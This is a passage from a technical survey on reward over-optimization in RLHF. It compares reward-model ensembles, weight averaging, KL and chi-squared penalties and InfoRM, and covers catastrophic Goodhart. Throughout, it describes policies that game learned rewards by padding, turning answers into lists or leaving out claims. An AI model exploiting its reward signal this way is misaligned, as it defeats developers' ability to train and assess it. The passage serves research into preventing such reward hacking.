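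*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted this approach to a single learned reward model. It located the proxy point in several runs against a gold model and used the most conservative one. Real training has no gold model, so developers would have to pay for human judgements or find another way to set the threshold. For image generation, *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) sets the threshold from the scores of real examples that have the desired attribute. Its reward rises almost linearly well below the threshold and then levels off, over a range set by the spread of the real examples' scores. A generated image can still reach the threshold without resembling the real examples.

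## What do ensembles of reward models prevent, and what do they miss?

Developers can try to detect exploits by scoring each answer with an ensemble of reward models. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that one of them overrates gets ordinary scores from the rest. Combining the scores then lowers the answer's reward, so training reinforces it less. If all the models overrate the same answer, combining their scores doesn't help.

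### Rules for combining scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules. With $R_i$ for the score from member $i$ of an ensemble of $k$ reward models, they are

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{WCO}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{UWO}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

Worst-case optimization (WCO) takes the lowest score, so a bad answer earns a high reward only if every member overrates it. Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by $\lambda$, from their mean, so an answer loses reward when the members disagree about it. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the rules give these rewards to three answers to the same prompt:

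| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | WCO | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Trick that one member overrates | 5.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 2.40 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Trick that all members overrate | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 | 4.00 | 3.90 | 4.00 |

Under the mean, a single score of 5.0 ranks the trick that only one member overrates above the honest answer, while WCO and UWO rank it below. But all three rules give the highest reward to the trick that every member overrates. Its scores are as close together as the honest answer's, so their spread doesn't reveal the problem.

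In this example, UWO ranks the honest answer above the one-member trick only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.12. The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

WCO has no such setting, but it needs the members' scores to share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't provide. Suppose the member that overrates the one-member trick scored every answer to this prompt 5 points lower. It would still score the trick 3 points above the honest answer, but its scores for both (−3.0 for the honest answer and 0.0 for the trick) would now be the lowest in the ensemble. WCO would use those scores and choose the trick. To prevent this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls every model's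 scores towards zero.

### Results with simulated preferences

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in 2023 with the gold-reward design described earlier. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the layer that outputs the score. The main results come from reward models with 44 million parameters.

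The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Worst-case optimization (WCO) and uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) showed no overoptimization with clean or noisy labels. Averaging the ensemble's rewards also avoided it with clean labels, but not when 25% of the labels were wrong. With clean labels, the ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model, rising to as much as about 75% higher with noisy labels.

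Under PPO, WCO and UWO alone reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.01 removed the rest without noticeably lowering gold reward. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization took a weight of 0.2, which significantly lowered the policy's gold reward.

The variance between the members' scores helps explain why UWO worked. With noisy labels, the variance grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on the members' mean score, so the policy was moving towards answers on which the members disagreed. Under UWO, the variance rose by only about 20%. Ensembles still helped when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy, and four members usually did about as well as five.

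However, the gold-reward design can't detect biases that the gold model learned from people. The label noise was also random, so it didn't favour any particular feature. Real annotators can share biases, and every reward model trained on their choices may learn them.

### Does different pretraining help?

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models per task at each size. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

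The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often disagreed about which of 16 new summaries was best. Two models with the same pretraining chose the same summary 57% of the time, and two with different pretraining did so 40% of the time. Held-out accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how differently two reward models will affect a policy.

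Ensembles also performed better when their members were pretrained differently. The table shows win rates over the SFT model for best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models, using the mean score. An even larger T5 reward model judged the outputs.

| Reward | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant's answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Ensemble, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
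| Ensemble, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The more conservative rules had no clear advantage here. With different pretraining, taking the minimum gave 88.3% on summaries, compared with 90.0% for the mean. Conservative rules did slightly better only on summaries with smaller reward models, where the members' individual errors may have been a bigger problem.

Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n, and there the ensembles' limits became visible. For the assistant policies trained with PPO against the smallest reward models, the judge gave these average rewards:

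| Reward | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Ensemble mean, same pretraining | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Ensemble mean, different pretraining | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model, quality fell each time Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the KL penalty. With an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, quality held up until the penalty reached 0.025, then dropped to almost nothing. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining avoided this collapse, but their quality still declined. When the reward models were larger, ensembles with different pretraining showed no decline on this measure.

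The judge may have scored the policies too highly, because it was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those data, ensembles still beat single reward models. But PaLM 2's judgements also showed more reward hacking, as win rates fell when policies moved further from the SFT model.

### Errors that every member shares

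Eisenstein and colleagues found that about half of the assistant's answers became lists, whether the policy trained on the ensemble or on any of three of its five members. Only about 8% of answers in the preference data were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries with more copying, but the policies increased both far beyond any pattern in the data.

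In another task, a policy learned to write news summaries that were factually consistent with the article. Its summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. Every ensemble member rewarded these changes, and ensembles brought only small gains on the task, whether or not the members shared their pretraining.

Even different pretraining did not make the errors of these ensembles' members different enough. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for examples that are hard to classify but underestimate it for examples far from the training data. Suppose five reward models learned from summaries of 20 to 40 words that longer ones are slightly better, and each model adds between 0.04 and 0.06 points per word. If the policy pads a 40-word summary to 90 words, every member's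 score rises by 2 to 3 points. The WCO reward rises by at least 2 points, and UWO penalises the padding little because the members disagree only slightly about the value of each extra word.

### How correlated errors limit the benefit

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculated how much shared errors reduce the value of extra members. Suppose $J$ reward models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of two members have an average correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the error in their mean score is

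$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

The effective size $J_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of members with uncorrelated errors that would do equally well:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Effective size, 5 members | Effective size, 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
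| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When ensemble members have a correlation of 0.5, adding 95 more to an ensemble of five helps less than adding one independent member. Afrin and Shihab estimated an effective size of about 1.5 for four reward models built on three families of language model, which corresponds to a correlation slightly above 0.5. They also cite Kohli, who found that nine frontier language models from seven families, used as judges, were worth only about two independent votes.

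A policy that searches harder can cancel an ensemble's benefit. Afrin and Shihab bounded how much the winner's score overstates its quality when a search picks the highest-scoring of $K$ answers. If extreme errors are rare enough, and leaving aside any constant offset for the prompt, the average overstatement is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $v$ describes the spread of the ensemble's error. With Gaussian errors, $v$ is the variance given above. Five members with a correlation of 0.5 lower this limit by about 23% compared with one member, but searching through about 320 answers instead of 32 raises it back to the limit for one member and 32 answers.

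The members' disagreement doesn't reveal how much error they share. Once their scores are on a common scale, the expected variance between them is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

The expected variance among the members' scores and the variance of their mean error always add up to $\sigma^2$, the error variance of a single member. For a given $\sigma^2$, the more closely the members agree, the more error remains after averaging. Members can agree because they are accurate or because they are wrong in the same way.

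Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish these cases. The scores of 4.0, 4.1 and 3.9 in the earlier example could come from an answer of quality 4 that the members judged well, or from an answer of quality 1 that every member overrated by about 3 points. Anything a developer could calculate from the scores, including the mean, minimum and variance, is the same in both cases. Without further assumptions about how the errors arise, measuring the shared error requires evidence about quality from outside the ensemble, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. It could come from human ratings or from checking an answer against a known solution.

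Noise in the anchor looks exactly like error shared by the ensemble's members, because if the anchor rates an answer one point too low, every member appears to overrate that answer by an extra point. Afrin and Shihab measured the effective size of 1.5 against a single held-out reward model, so noise in that model could have made the figure too low. The figure could also be too high, because an anchor that shares the members' biases would hide them.

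One proposed method uses two anchors. A developer subtracts each anchor's ratings from the ensemble's scores and calculates the covariance between the two sets of differences. Noise in the anchors cancels out on average if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's. In a simulation, the method's estimate was within 0.002 of the true variance, 0.625, at every noise level. Suitable anchors are harder to find in practice. Two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which have no answer key to show which model is right.

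Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles on mathematics, where an answer key can measure quality. They had a small language model write 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems and used five reward models to choose among them. At least one solution was correct for 44 problems. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct solution for 12 of these, compared with 13 for either the minimum score or a rule that penalises disagreement, and 9 for the best single reward model. None of the rules differed reliably from the mean. The five-member ensemble chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single member (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also clearly reduced how much the chosen solution's score overstated its quality. The counts are small and the generator was weak, solving only 3% of the items, but the results suggest that an ensemble can make scores less inflated without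 making the selection much better.

### The price of extra members

Training five reward models takes five times as much compute as training one, and all five must score every answer during reinforcement learning. At two bytes per parameter, five 7-billion-parameter reward models take up 70 gigabytes of memory, compared with 14 for one. Coste and colleagues argue that the extra compute is still relatively small, because fine-tuning extra copies of a pretrained model takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one. Their argument doesn't apply to the more effective ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, because each member of those ensembles had to be pretrained separately.

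Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, reduced the cost of scoring to that of a single model. They fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates, and sometimes from different checkpoints of the SFT model. They then averaged the models' weights $\phi_m$ number by number:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_m$$

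Averaging weights wouldn't work for networks trained separately from scratch, because a given neuron may have a different function in each. Shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned models similar enough to average. When Ramé and colleagues mixed the weights of two reward models, the resulting model's accuracy on unfamiliar test pairs was at least as high as the average of the two models' accuracies.

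In WARM's summarization experiments, a policy trained against the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model, according to a metric that stood in for true preferences. Averaging more models improved quality and delayed its eventual decline. This is consistent with the late fall in win rate that Fu and colleagues saw under WARM.

Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging reward models' weights, as WARM does, protects against wrong labels better than averaging their scores. Each training run memorises wrong labels differently, so averaging the weights weakens this memorisation and keeps what the runs share. By the same reasoning, it should also keep any bias that every run learns. WARM also can't average models with different pretraining, and because it produces only one score, WCO and UWO have no disagreement to use.

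Another way to reduce an ensemble's compute is to have its members share everything except their output heads. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) puts three linear heads on one language model and uses the lowest of the three scores as the reward. Taking the minimum is essential because each head computes a weighted sum of the same internal vector, so the mean of the three would be another weighted sum, which a single head could produce.

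They tested this with a policy and reward models of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, again with 25% label noise. Under PPO, the three heads achieved a gold reward similar to that of three separate reward models, and both avoided the decline seen with a single one. The separate models each needed three passes through the preference data, while the shared model needed only one. Ahmed and colleagues report large savings in memory and time but give no measurements. For an ensemble of five, the designs compare as follows:

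| Design | Pretraining runs | Fine-tuning runs | Full models needed for scoring | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different pretraining | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Same pretraining | 1 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| WARM | 1 | 5 | 1 | No |
| Five heads | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The heads' errors are likely to be highly correlated, since none of the heads can use information missing from the shared vector. A compromise is to give each member its own low-rank adapters, small sets of trainable weights added inside a shared language model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with separate adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

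In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) apply the worst-case idea without a separate reward model. They split the preference data into parts and train a policy on each, using low-rank adapters. An answer's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability any policy gives it, after a correction for each policy. They report consistent improvements over ordinary direct preference optimization on language models of 7 to 34 billion parameters.

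The exact version of this method takes more computation to answer a prompt when the policies disagree. It draws an answer from one policy and accepts it at random, with a lower chance of acceptance if another policy gives that answer a low probability. Suppose there are two possible answers, and one policy gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% while the other gives them 10% and 90%. Without the correction, the lower probability for each answer is 10%. These add up to 20%, so the method needs five draws on average to produce one answer. It would need only one if the policies agreed completely. Barla and colleagues also describe a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token.

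## What does a KL penalty prevent, and what does it cost?

A KL penalty leaves the reward unchanged and penalizes the policy for moving away from the SFT model, whereas information constraints, caps and ensembles all change the reward. A reward model is usually most accurate on answers like those in its training data, many of which come from supervised models. A policy that stays close to the SFT model should therefore produce fewer answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

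### The objective and its optimum

With $r(y)$ for the reward of an answer $y$ and $\eta$ for the penalty's weight, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y)\right] - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})$$

One common way to apply the penalty is to subtract $\eta \log\left(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y)\right)$ from the reward of each answer the policy writes, because the average of that log-ratio is the KL divergence. The best possible policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r(y)/\eta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

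$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\eta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\eta}$$

This is because the objective, written in terms of $\pi^*$, equals $\eta \log Z - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when the policy is $\pi^*$.

Suppose the SFT model uses a trick in one answer out of 1,000. The reward model gives the trick 5 points and every ordinary answer 1 point. At $\eta = 1$, the optimum multiplies the trick's odds by $e^4$, or about 55. At $\eta = 0.5$, the factor is $e^8$, or about 2,981.

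| Penalty weight $\eta$ | Share of answers that use the trick | Average reward | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 5.2% | 1.21 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 74.9% | 4.00 | 4.61 |
| 0.25 | 99.99% | 5.00 | 6.91 |

The share passes one half at a weight of about 0.58, so a modest change in the weight can turn an occasional trick into the policy's usual answer. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\eta$, so a weight that is safe for one reward model may be far too low for another. The table shows the result of complete optimisation, but real training may stop well short of it.

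The penalty works best against answers that the SFT model almost never gives. If the SFT model produced a piece of gibberish once in a billion attempts, the gibberish would need a reward about 21 points higher than that of other answers to make up half of the output at $\eta = 1$.

### Good departures cost as much as bad ones

The optimum depends on an answer's reward and its original probability, neither of which measures true quality. Every number in the table would be the same if the rare answer were a correct solution to a hard problem, found by the SFT model once in 1,000 attempts, so a KL weight that keeps the trick below 1% of answers would also keep that solution below 1%.

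The penalty is weak against exploits that the SFT model already uses often, such as extra length. Suppose the SFT model pads 30% of its answers, and the reward model overrates padding by 1 point. At $\eta = 1$, the padded share rises to 54%, for a KL divergence of 0.12 nats. That is less than the divergence required for the rare trick to reach 5%.

Gao and colleagues point out that KL divergence also counts changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, while a small, targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding very little KL. If the SFT model opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly", a policy that always does so has a divergence of at least 4.6 nats, about the same as a policy that uses the trick three quarters of the time. IBL, a penalty from Miao and colleagues, measures distance in InfoRM's latent representation instead.

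### A better policy or an earlier stop?

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affects gold reward much as stopping training early does. They trained with several penalty weights, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, policies trained with a penalty earned more proxy reward but no measurable extra gold reward. The penalty only made gold reward level off earlier.

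Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of all their other experiments because it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. PPO already limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which indirectly slows its drift from the SFT model. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though they couldn't explain why. They warn that their finding may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

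The finding is compatible with experiments in which a stronger penalty improved the results, such as those of Eisenstein and colleagues. A stronger penalty also makes the policy change less during training, so these experiments can't show whether the penalty led to better changes or only had the same effect as stopping earlier.

Even if the penalty does no more than early stopping would, it is easier to use. A penalised policy tends to settle at some distance from the initial policy, so the developer doesn't have to choose the right moment to stop. The developer still has to choose the penalty's weight, which also requires some measure of true quality.

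### When reward errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty can fail however large its weight. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error. Whether the penalty can fail depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare among the SFT model's answers. A distribution is heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve:

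$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{ax}\, P(U > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0$$

A normal distribution doesn't meet this condition, but a power law such as $P(U > x) = x^{-3}$ does.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed while true quality is light-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the SFT model. These policies are practically no better than the SFT model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

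The proof constructs such a policy. It takes all the answers that score above a high threshold $t$ and raises their combined probability to $c/t$. Each of them scores more than $t$, so the average reward rises by about $c$ or more. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U > t)}$$

As the threshold rises, $c/t$ shrinks and the logarithm grows. Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the product falls to zero. Under an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$, and the product doesn't vanish. For a gain of at least about 10 points ($c = 10$), the figures are:

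| Threshold $t$ | New share of answers above $t$ | KL in nats if $P(U>t) = t^{-3}$ | KL in nats if $P(U>t) = e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the exponential tail, a policy needs a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats to gain 10 points. A policy can gain the same amount under the power law with almost no penalty, while behaving normally in 99,999 answers out of 100,000. Raising $\eta$ doesn't prevent this, because a higher threshold can always reduce the divergence further.

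The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalised training would more likely increase the proxy reward and the KL divergence together, which leaves room for true quality to improve. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence or adjusts the penalty to keep the divergence near a target. A policy at the cap can get more proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme, but to stay within the cap it must then exploit less often or lower the quality of its other answers. They argue that once the proxy reward is large, lowering quality yields more proxy reward than exploiting less often.

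A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. PAR's rewards, for example, lie between 0 and 1, so a policy can't raise its average reward by more than $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, it can gain at most 0.1. But bounding the reward can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where a few huge gains or losses may matter most and a capped reward wouldn't reflect their size.

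They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

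Random sampling rarely finds the most extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. The best one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that using it in 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of about 13 nats. That would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These two models therefore don't seem to meet the condition for catastrophic Goodhart, although no search can cover all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences.

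Light-tailed errors alone don't make a reward safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit if quality has no upper bound. Their proof requires errors that are both light-tailed and independent of quality. In one of their counterexamples, the errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for middling answers, so the highest proxy scores go mostly to middling answers with large positive errors. They suspect this kind of dependence explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed.

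### Penalising rare answers more heavily

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y)} - 1\right]$$

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, while chi-squared averages the ratio minus one. An answer that becomes 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared average.

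Their argument starts from the correlation $\rho$ between proxy and true reward among the SFT model's answers, which they assume is positive. Let $G_{\text{true}}$ and $G_{\text{proxy}}$ be the policy's gains over the SFT model, each in standard deviations of that reward among the SFT model's answers. They prove that

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

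Suppose the SFT model gives good and poor answers equally often, apart from a trick that it uses once in 1,000 answers. True reward is 1 for a good answer and −1 for a poor one or the trick. The proxy agrees except that it gives the trick 5 points. The correlation is still 0.98, because the trick is so rare. Two possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Proxy gain | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
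|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives good answers | 0.98 | 1.0 | at least 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Always uses the trick | 4.94 | 31.6 | at least −1.00 | −1.00 |

The trick's proxy gain is five times as large, but the chi-squared term more than cancels it. With a KL penalty instead, the trick would score higher at any weight below about 0.64.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore suggest subtracting $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation. The penalty can be smaller when the proxy correlates more strongly with true reward. Estimating $\rho$ requires some measurements of true reward, but only on the SFT model's answers. If a policy's gain in proxy reward exceeds the penalty, its true reward has improved. But they also construct cases where a better policy exists and no policy's gain exceeds the penalty.

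The chi-squared divergence also blocks the construction behind catastrophic Goodhart. If the proxy's standard deviation $\sigma$ is finite, the average proxy reward can't rise by more than $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so a small divergence allows only a small gain. In the power-law example, the policy that puts 0.1% of its answers above 10,000 has a KL divergence of 0.020 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about one million. However, a rare correct solution incurs the same large penalty as a rare trick.

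Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Training without a penalty lowered the gold reward from the SFT model's 16.37 to 9.16. The table gives the median of five runs at each weight.

| Penalty weight | Gold reward, chi-squared | Gold reward, KL |
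|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |

At their best weights, the two penalties are only 0.13 apart, and both improve little on the SFT model. The chi-squared penalty is more reliable, though. Its policies beat the SFT model over a hundredfold range of weights, while the KL policies did so at only two of the weights. When GPT-4o-mini compared the policies trained at the best weights with the SFT model, the chi-squared policies won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons across five runs. The KL policies won between 11.9% and 53.8%, because one run ended in reward hacking. A developer without a gold model would find it hard to pick the best weight, so having a wide range of weights that work matters more than the small difference between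 the best results.

When a policy acts over many steps, it also matters whether the penalty compares the policy's choices or the situations it reaches with those of the starting policy. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the proxy reward put weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the starting policy in its choices, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Only penalties on the situations reached led to a policy better than the starting one. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to diverge for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

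### What recent training recipes do

Several recent recipes for reasoning models weaken or drop the KL penalty. Many of them check the final answer with a program, so they have less need to keep the policy where a learned reward model is accurate. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025) cites two 2025 studies that proposed removing the penalty to let the policy explore freely. *LORE* (2025), which trains a model to judge the relevance of search results, similarly argues that after enough supervised fine-tuning, its model already reasons and formats its output as intended, and a penalty would keep it from finding better ways to reason.

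The effect of dropping the penalty varies. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model with three versions of GRPO. Without the penalty, average accuracy over five benchmarks rose by 0.6 and 0.2 points in two versions and fell by 0.8 in the third. The policies apparently stayed close to the starting model anyway. In *APO* (2025), a model that reasons about images and text learned faster without the penalty, but its reasoning later deteriorated as it moved away from the starting model. With the penalty, it improved less but more steadily, and it preserved its existing skills better, scoring higher on general benchmarks.

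*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a small KL penalty (weight 0.001) when training language models on school mathematics problems. In separate experiments with small models trained from scratch, GRPO collapsed without a penalty when the reward came only at the end of a task. The penalty in those experiments measured distance from the recent policy that generated the training data, so its purpose was to stabilise the updates.

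These are individual research projects, and they don't show what the largest developers do. They also provide little evidence about training against a learned reward model, where the original reason for the penalty still applies. Fu and colleagues trained against one in 2025 and kept a small penalty.

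## Which approach does better on the same tasks?

Researchers usually test a new method with their own models, data and judge, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Miao and colleagues came closest to a common test by training policies on the same prompts against InfoRM, ensembles, WARM and a standard reward model with and without a KL penalty. They did this first in 2024 and then with four language models in 2025. InfoRM did best in nearly every comparison. The exception was a set of safety prompts, where a standard reward model with a KL penalty did better on two of the four language models.

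### The 2024 simulation

In 2024, Miao and colleagues began with the gold-reward design. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the gold model was a reward model built on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot. They trained the SFT model on 10,000 examples from AlpacaFarm and the gold model on 20,000 preference pairs. The SFT model then generated two answers to each of the prompts from those 20,000 pairs, the gold model labeled one as better, and they trained the proxy reward models on these labels. PPO used another 20,000 prompts. In one version, they reversed 25% of the gold model's labels.

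With a standard proxy of 1.4 billion parameters, gold reward fell late in training while proxy reward kept rising, and the reversed labels made this much worse. With InfoRM, both rewards kept rising with or without the reversed labels. Miao and colleagues also trained policies against a UWO ensemble, but they mainly discuss the standard reward model. They left the ensemble out of their experiments with smaller proxies and unfamiliar prompts.

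With noisy labels, raising the KL penalty's weight to 0.001 made training with the standard reward model more stable, but higher weights reduced the final gold reward. InfoRM did better at every weight tested. The 0.001 threshold probably doesn't apply elsewhere, since Coste and colleagues needed a weight of 0.2 in a very similar experiment.

### Dialogue and summaries

Miao and colleagues then trained reward models on human preferences. For dialogue, they started from Vicuna-7B and used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For summarization, they used Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers, judging each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that InfoRM won and lost. The rest were ties.

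| Opponent | Anthropic helpful | Anthropic harmless | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 57.0 / 16.0 | 57.1 / 16.6 | 48.9 / 20.2 | 73.1 / 9.5 |
| Standard reward model | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
| Standard with KL penalty | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |
| UWO ensemble | 43.1 / 23.8 | 49.3 / 15.9 | 37.3 / 24.9 | 61.4 / 10.5 |
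| WARM | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 | 30.3 / 29.2 | 63.1 / 18.3 |

InfoRM won more often than it lost in every comparison. Its lead (wins minus losses) over the policy trained with the standard reward model was about the same as its lead over the SFT model, which suggests that by the end of training the standard policy was little or no better than the SFT model.

InfoRM's leads were smallest on AlpacaFarm, where it practically tied with WARM. AlpacaFarm was also the only test set whose prompts came from a different source than the training data. That is a little surprising, since InfoRM is more accurate than a standard reward model mainly on unfamiliar data.

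The KL penalty in the table has a weight of 0.001, which worked best here as it had in the simulation. These are InfoRM's wins and losses against the standard reward model at each weight:

| KL weight | Anthropic helpful | Anthropic harmless | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 |
| 0.0001 | 52.9 / 14.3 | 51.2 / 12.7 | 43.1 / 24.3 |
| 0.001 | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 |
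| 0.01 | 54.4 / 16.1 | 51.3 / 11.1 | 43.6 / 22.6 |
| 0.05 | 59.9 / 11.4 | 55.9 / 12.7 | 44.1 / 21.0 |
| 0.1 | 62.0 / 11.2 | 59.9 / 10.9 | 40.1 / 17.7 |

On the helpfulness prompts, the best KL penalty reduced InfoRM's lead from 42.5 points to 29.5. A penalty of 0.1 was too strong and increased the lead to 50.8, so it did more harm than using no penalty.

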